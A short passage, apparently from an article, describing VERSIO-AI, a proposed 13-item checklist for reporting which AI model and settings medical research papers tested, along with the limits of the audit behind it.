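As a remedy, they propose VERSIO-AI, a 13-item checklist for reporting which system a paper tested and in what configuration. They designed it as a small addition to existing standards for medical research, and as a standalone form for the many papers those standards don't cover. They want journal editors and reviewers to enforce it, and funders to require it for grants and pay for access to current models. Without that money, most researchers would comply with a disclosure rule by accurately reporting that they had tested old models.

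The checklist can't show what a missing setting would have changed, and a paper that completes every item may still have used a poor prompt. The audit is also limited, because Gringras and Salahshoor did not rerun any of the experiments. They stress that "distance from the frontier is not distance from truth". The best current model might still fail a task that a weak model failed in 2024. To find out, somebody would have to repeat the test with a current model and serious elicitation.
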